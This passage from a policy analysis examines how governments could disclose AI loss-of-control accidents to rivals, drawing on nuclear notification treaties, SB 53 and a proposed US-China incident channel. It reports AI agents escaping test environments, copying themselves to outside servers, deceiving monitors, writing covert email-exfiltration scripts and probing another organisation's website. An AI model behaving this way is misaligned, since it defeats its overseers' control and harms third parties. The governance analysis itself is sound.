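Other Chinese officials treated the accidents as a security and regulatory problem. At a press conference on 1 September, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration of China said that incidents at several technology companies had highlighted the risk of advanced models losing control. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that she also accused some countries of pursuing "technological hegemony" through export controls and misleading tests of foreign models. *Who's watching the machines?* (Yang, 2026), a commentary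 in the state magazine Beijing Review, says the Hugging Face intrusion exposed a fault line in AI security governance.

China showed signs of greater alarm about American AI. In September Chen Yixin, its minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models, including ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. He also called for stronger AI security, as reported in Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He was concerned about what the models could do, and the disclosures had given him fresh evidence of it. An admission may therefore make a rival see more danger, as people who fear sabotage or attack assume, and the rival may respond by improving its defenses.

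Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* helps explain the mild response. Brian Tse, who runs an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, said the incidents had helped push AI up the government's list of priorities. But he said Beijing sees AI as a technology that regulation can manage, like electricity or the automobile, and not as a "god-in-a-box". A government with that view would treat an escaped agent more as a safety problem than as the start of a rival's bid for dominance.

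China's foreign ministry was more defensive when reporters asked about American calls to slow AI development. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reports that on 14 September a spokesman warned against "threat narratives" and malicious competition. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China worries about security being used to restrict its technology. If he is right, and an American accident notice came with demands for new limits on AI, Beijing might see it as an attempt to hold China back.

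Russia's response was vaguer. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of its Security Council, said that AI was quite likely to cause damage, but that it was unclear whether it would destroy humanity. Taran reports in *«Угроза более чем реальна»* (2026) that Medvedev wanted countries to try to agree on principles for using AI but expected corporate greed to prevent it. He was commenting on AI in general, so his remarks are poor evidence of how Russia would respond to a particular accident.

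Less is known about accidents in China. The best-known escape by a Chinese model happened on British computers in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Kevin Xu, an American investor, told AFP that such issues do not "go viral in public in China". Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, calls for direct channels for American and Chinese companies and researchers to share safety information. The two governments have discussed a channel of their own, but no Chinese admission has yet shown how Washington would respond. American officials are probably at least as suspicious of Beijing as Beijing is of them, so it would be unwise to assume that they would stay calm.

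### Did the law require these reports?

The companies seem to have made most of these disclosures voluntarily. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its "voluntary actions", and said it would support a mandatory one. The figure of more than 80 incidents may be an exception, because California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and the company probably had less choice about what to tell the state's investigators.

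California's SB 53 was the most obvious law requiring companies to report AI incidents. According to O'Melveny's summary, three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve actual harm, such as death or injury. A California State Assembly staff analysis noted that amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. The narrower definition spares companies from reporting every minor fault, but leaves out many near misses, which could warn the government before anyone gets hurt.

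The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive monitors about their misbehavior. That sounds similar, but a court might not find that the July intrusion met the legal test. If the intrusion did meet it, and the law's 15-day reporting period began when OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July, the report was due by 3 August.

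The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed such a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, according to the bill text in Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*. The statute, as published by CounselStack, also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let only staff with a need to know see developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally.

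SB 53 limits this confidentiality by allowing the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services to share an incident report with the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. They must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals each year. Foreign governments are not among the recipients of the reports, so a rival would have to learn of an incident from the company, the federal government or a leak.

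A confidential report could still give the federal government time to decide what to tell a rival. But a lawsuit can end that secrecy, as California's did when it revealed how many incidents OpenAI had acknowledged. A president might tell Beijing about one accident and then have to explain why a court filing mentioned 80. Officials who want to manage an admission would need to find out what state investigators already know.

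### How far do these cases test the fear?

None of the 2026 accidents came close to the conditions that would make an admission most dangerous. Companies made the disclosures, so no government had to admit that it had lost control of a national project. The harm was limited, and the agents were mostly trying to complete tests or routine research tasks. Australia, the foreign state most visibly affected, is an American ally and very unlikely to consider bombing a data center in the United States. No Chinese or Russian government network is publicly known to have been affected.

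The cases also came from a short period when such accidents were new, which may partly explain governments' patience. In the RAND essay *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a normal part of national life, and that countries that manage them well could overtake those that develop AI faster. A rival that believed this would have less reason to attack an accident-prone project, since the accidents would already be slowing its owner down. But repeated accidents could exhaust the rival's patience, especially if they kept reaching its own networks.

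Later cases add little evidence about foreign governments. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Two days earlier, news had emerged that agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs had repeatedly probed the website of Epoch AI, another research organization, in October, trying to break in. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian blog's summary, notes that Epoch AI could not independently confirm which model had powered the agents and had to rely on Trajectory Labs, which said it was Google's. A government would find it much harder to accept a hostile country's word about an intrusion that came from there.

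The lack of a known attack is good evidence that no missile strike took place, because nobody could hide one for long, but it is very weak evidence against covert sabotage. Suppose an analyst thought in July that there was a 20% chance a rival would respond to the disclosures with sabotage, and only a 10% chance that any such sabotage would become public by December. Hearing nothing by then would lower the analyst's estimate only to about 18% (0.18/0.98). These figures are invented, but the result would be similar for any operation that was likely to stay secret.

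Sabotage might also be mistaken for a malfunction. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said a technology contact believed that superintelligence could be responsible, though he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigations pointed to ordinary technical problems, including a router installation and a software bug. If a rival secretly corrupted an AI laboratory's training run, its engineers might well blame a bug.

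## How could a state admit an accident without inviting an attack?

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons and nuclear power. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of accidents that might look like the start of a war. After Chernobyl, a larger group of countries agreed to report accidents that could send radiation across a border. Neither treaty covers AI, but their drafters also had to decide which accidents a state must report and how much it must reveal.

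### Two nuclear treaties

The Accident Measures Agreement of 1971 requires the American and Soviet (now Russian) governments to "notify each other immediately" of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The government whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each government must also give notice of planned missile launches toward the other country, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if they could create a risk of war. The duty to report an incident depends on the risk of war, however little damage the incident does. A similar rule for AI would cover an escaped agent that had harmed nobody but might look like a foreign attack.

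The two governments have used the rules mostly for missile launches. They set up offices to exchange such messages in 1987 and extended the duty to more launches the next year. The system has stayed in use even when relations were very bad. In November 2024, Russia said it had used the system to warn the United States about 30 minutes before firing a new missile at Ukraine.

The duty to report a possible accidental detonation has hardly been tested in public. The closest case came in October 1986, when a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire near Bermuda. Within about a day Mikhail Gorbachev sent Ronald Reagan a private message assuring him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, and the Soviet government announced the accident publicly. Reagan offered help, and the two men met as planned in Reykjavik a week later. Gorbachev revealed little by writing, since American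 aircraft could see the submarine on the surface.

In November 1979, a training program in an American warning computer set off a false warning of a Soviet missile attack. After newspapers reported the error, Leonid Brezhnev complained to Jimmy Carter in a secret letter. Brezhnev might have been less suspicious if the United States had promptly explained the error to him.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to "forthwith notify" countries that may be affected by radiation from an accident at its reactors, fuel plants or waste sites. The notice must give the accident's nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. States do not have to report nuclear weapons accidents, but under Article 3 they "may notify" others of them, and the five recognized nuclear powers said at the time that they would.

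Japan told the International Atomic Energy Agency about the Fukushima accident on the day it began. Other accidents have gone unreported. In 2017 European instruments detected radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied having had an accident. In 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site killed at least five nuclear specialists. Nearby monitoring stations stopped sending data abroad, and a Russian official said sharing it was voluntary. A state would probably treat an accident in a military AI laboratory more like the 2019 explosion than like Fukushima.

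Neither treaty forbids a government from exploiting what it learns from a notice. The 1986 convention even lets governments use the information "without restriction" unless the sender gave it in confidence.

### The American–Chinese channel

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry described it in nearly the same words, differing mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

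Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

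Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on which incidents the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country might be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The government in the invented case of the overnight copies would have nothing to report under Chan's threshold, but it might under Triolo's, depending on whose servers the copies had entered.

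It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place, because neither government appears to have confirmed it as of early December. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of trade talks. A Taiwanese newspaper report, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said they had confirmed the next one for 27 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the week before that date, and Trump then announced that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

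Neither appears to have promised not to exploit a notice. Any such promise should be in writing, because a government could easily deny or reinterpret an unwritten one. Bessent has said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this.

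The two governments would also need to agree beforehand on how to pass a notice between trade officials and military officers. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September dialogue, while the two militaries discuss dangerous encounters in separate meetings. If an escaped American AI agent entered a Chinese military network, the explanation might reach trade officials in Beijing while military officers were deciding how to respond.

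### A pledge not to attack

Mazarr suggests that the United States make a formal doctrine of its commitment not to preempt China's AI progress. He also suggests public assurances, visible restraint in using new AI capabilities, and joint work on dangers that both countries fear, such as AI-designed biological weapons.

A pledge could restrain a rival by making an attack more costly to its reputation. In the earlier model, the rival attacked after a bare admission because this spared it an expected loss of 12.5 at a cost of 10. If breaking a public promise cost the rival another 3, the total cost would be 13, and it would hold back. (These numbers are again invented.)

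Mazarr's version of the pledge protects a country's AI progress, so a rival might argue that it doesn't cover destroying an escaped system. In a narrower pledge designed for accidents, each government could promise not to attack or sabotage a project because of anything it learned from a notice, as long as the sender kept the affected machines off and answered questions. A frightened rival would be giving up less than if it promised to leave all foreign AI projects alone permanently. A government could still break the promise through covert sabotage without anyone finding out.

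India and Pakistan offer a useful precedent for disclosing potential targets to a rival. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites and their coordinates every January since 1992. They fought in 1999 and again in May 2025, but neither is known to have attacked a listed site. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because both countries have nuclear weapons, an attack might spread radiation across the region, and the lists need not include every secret site.

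### Telling the rival first

A government could tell its rival privately first, roughly as Gorbachev told Reagan, but it should announce the accident publicly soon after. A rival that knows about a secret accident can threaten to reveal it, and the owners of outside servers need a warning too. The government can deal with both problems by stating in the private notice when it will go public. A few hours' notice might be enough for the rival's engineers to start searching their networks.

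A private notice can also fail if the government that receives it does not pass it to the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. A warning about an AI accident would be just as useless if it did not reach the people who monitor the rival's networks for attacks.

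Triolo expects the American–Chinese channel to need dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, communication should quickly reach both countries' leaders. It might be practical to send every notice to the technical staff and name in advance the few kinds of incident that they must immediately report to a minister.

### What should the notice contain?

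A state could limit its notice to the accident's effects, what it has done to contain them and what help it needs. Nuclear notices usually give a location because neighboring countries need to know where the fallout will go. An AI notice can often leave out the laboratory's location, since the danger to other countries comes from the places the system has reached.

For the invented case, in which engineers stopped the system after six hours, the government might write:

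> At 01:00 UTC today, an AI system at a company in our country began copying itself to outside servers without permission. Engineers shut it down at 07:00 UTC. The machines it ran on will stay off while we investigate, and we have invited an observer from a third country to confirm this. We have found and disabled copies on 14 servers in five countries, none of them yours. We cannot yet rule out others. We know of no damage, but we have not finished checking the servers' records. We have found no sign that anyone ordered the system to do this. We attach the addresses of the 14 servers and digital fingerprints of the copied files, so that your engineers can search your networks. If you find a copy, we ask that you disconnect the machine, preserve its records and call the number below. Our engineers are available at all hours. We will announce the accident publicly at 18:00 UTC today and will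 write to you again before then.

| Line | What it reveals | What it withholds | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | When the escape began and that the system could copy itself | The company, the model, the site and the escape route | The rival needs the time to search its records, but the other details would mainly help an attacker |
| 2 | A six-hour response, and that the machines are off | How the engineers noticed and stopped the system | The rival needs to know that the original system is no longer running |
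| 3 | How far the system is known to have spread | How the engineers traced the copies | Admitting doubt now makes a later correction less suspicious |
| 4 | That the investigation is incomplete | What the records show so far | An early claim that there was no damage might prove false |
| 5 | That the sender considers this an accident | The system's instructions and activity logs | The logs could reveal valuable skills, so the sender can hold them back unless the rival finds an intrusion |
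| 6 | Where the known copies were | The model itself | The rival can check this part of the account |
| 7 | That the sender wants help and will give it | The names of its engineers | Cooperation gives the rival an alternative to acting alone |
| 8 | When the news will become public | What the public statement will say | The rival's leaders can prepare, and cannot threaten to reveal a secret |

Line 2 contains the most awkward disclosure. The six-hour figure would help a saboteur, but the rival needs to know when the system was active to search its own networks properly. The sender could give a vaguer time, such as "overnight", but this would slow the search and raise more suspicion.

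The digital fingerprints in line 6 are short codes calculated from the files. A matching code identifies an exact copy, but nobody can rebuild the model from the code. A copy that had altered itself would have a different fingerprint, so a search that found nothing would not prove that the rival's networks were free of copies.

The sender must also be careful about which server addresses it shares. All 14 servers in the example have been cleaned, but if the list included servers still running copies of the model, the rival could take the model from them. The government could ask the owners of those servers to disconnect them first, and immediately tell the rival only about servers in the rival's own country.

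The sample notice describes what happened without using the term "loss of control", which readers may interpret in different ways. It states that the known copies are contained, but makes no claim about any others and does not claim that the danger is over. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from threat neutralization, which removes the threat before anyone relaxes the containment. By his account, reconnecting the machines after containment alone would bring back the original danger.

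A Chinese company has published something like a very short notice. In October an American research team reported a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent seeking information from a map app. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), Tencent's AI division said that some agents had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior", that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models, and that its review had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. The quoted statement covers cause and intent, but not whether the agents had stopped or how others could check. That may be enough for a map app, but if the same agents had entered a power company's network, American officials would have wanted something closer to lines 2, 3 and 6.

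A short notice can still fail if the rival assumes the worst about what it omits. The sender could reduce this risk by explaining why it left details out and by preparing answers to the most likely questions before sending the notice.

### Confirmation by a third party

The observer in line 2 would let the rival check that the system was off without sending its own inspectors into the building. The observer might come from a country that both governments trust, watch the operators cut the power, and then stay or install a sealed power meter. The rival would then be less likely to think it had to attack to stop the system.

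Chernobyl is a rough precedent. Less than two weeks after the explosion, Hans Blix, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, flew over the damaged reactor in a helicopter. This gave other countries an account from someone outside the Soviet government, although Blix relied partly on what Soviet officials told him.

Unlike a burning reactor, an AI model can be moved to another city, so an observer might truthfully report that a building was dark while the developers ran the same system elsewhere. Confirming a shutdown is therefore most useful for a large system that needs scarce hardware, because it would be harder to restart at another site. The observer would also learn where the building was, and the rival might have bribed or hacked the observer.

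Confirmation could also be too slow, because no existing body has the job of checking that an AI system is off, and agreeing on one during a crisis could take weeks. Before any serious accident, the two governments would need to choose the observer, agree on what it may see and practice a visit.

### Making reports routine

If a government reports only disasters, every notice will frighten its rival. Regular reports of small incidents would make a single notice less alarming.

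Suppose, using invented figures, that under a high reporting threshold a harmless project would send one notice every ten years and a dangerous project would send three. A notice would then triple the odds that the project is dangerous, and a rival that had put the chance of danger at 10% would raise it to 25%. Under a lower threshold, the harmless project might send ten notices a year and the dangerous one twelve. Each ordinary notice would then multiply the odds by only 1.2, and the rival's estimate would rise from 10% to about 12%. A report of a serious accident would still alarm the rival more than a report of a minor one.

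Routine contact would also show which officials answer messages and whether translations cause confusion. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for such contact in the title of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The two militaries already hold an annual review of their rules for safe encounters at sea and in the air, and they met for it in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). An equivalent meeting on AI could review each side's incidents from the past year and settle disagreements about which ones deserved a notice.

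Such meetings may stop when they are most needed. China canceled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. A separate memorandum on preventing military accidents has made slow progress amid differing views within the American administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

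One country might also report far more incidents than the other. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which they are already struggling to improve abroad. If American companies reported dozens of incidents and Chinese companies reported two, American officials might suspect Chinese companies of hiding some, and Chinese officials might conclude that American systems were out of control. Triolo thinks both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents. Somani and colleagues found that companies' own safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, so voluntary reports would be hard to compare.

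An agreed scale for rating accidents would help. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (failed controls and harm at scale). Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use, while Level 4 includes measurable harm or evidence that a system strategically concealed its actions. The invented case might be Level 2 on the first morning and Level 4 by evening if the logs showed that the system had hidden its copies. The institute designed the levels to monitor overall risk, so governments would have to adapt them to single accidents. They could then exchange brief monthly lists of lower-level accidents and send urgent notices about higher-level ones.

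### Making an attack less rewarding

A government can also prepare so that an attack would achieve little, whatever the rival believes. In the AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want a more resilient AI ecosystem, and they want the United States to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled military capabilities. The strategy is meant to avoid a strategic disaster however the AI race goes and to keep leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

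In the earlier model, resilience lowers e, the share of the danger that an attack would remove. Lowering e from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the belief needed to justify an attack from 0.20 to 0.50 (10/20), so the bare admission that raised the rival's belief to 0.25 would no longer provoke an attack.

In addition to resilience, Mazarr wants the United States to keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape punishment. But retaliation requires knowing who attacked, so the threat of it deters covert sabotage less than it deters missile attacks.

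Resilience helps most with an accident if it protects the services around an AI system more than the system itself. If hospitals and banks could keep working without a particular data center, the government could switch it off within minutes of an escape and report that it had done so. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that in larger emergencies, leaders are more likely to authorize a drastic shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable. An experimental system, by contrast, should probably stay in one place with a reliable off switch. That would make it easier to attack, but an attacker would have less reason to do so once it was off.

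A rival with well-protected infrastructure, such as power stations, has less to fear from another country's escaped AI agent, so it has less reason to act on the first alarming notice. A government could therefore make its own admissions safer by advising rivals on how to defend against escaped agents, though the same advice might help them resist the government's own hackers.

### What is a promise worth when survival is at stake?

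A pledge not to exploit a notice is least reliable when the notice is most frightening. No court or police force could make a major power keep it. If leaders believed that a rival's AI was about to destroy their state, the embarrassment of breaking a promise would hardly stop them. In the model, suppose the loss they fear is 1,000 instead of 100. At a belief of 0.25, an attack would spare them an expected loss of 125. Attacking would itself bring them a loss of 10 without the pledge and 13 with it, so the pledge makes no difference.

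Advocates of a pledge can reply that it would matter in less extreme cases, which are far more common. They can also point out that an attack would probably only delay the project, and that the attacker would receive no more warnings. A rival that expects to need future warnings has a selfish reason not to exploit this one, even if it doesn't care about its reputation.

The reply is reasonable, but it fails if the rival believes that a single strike could permanently remove the danger, as it might if a very capable system were still running in one known building. A government in that position should cut the system's power before it sends the notice, or tell the rival exactly what is preventing a shutdown, rather than rely on a promise or wait for an observer.
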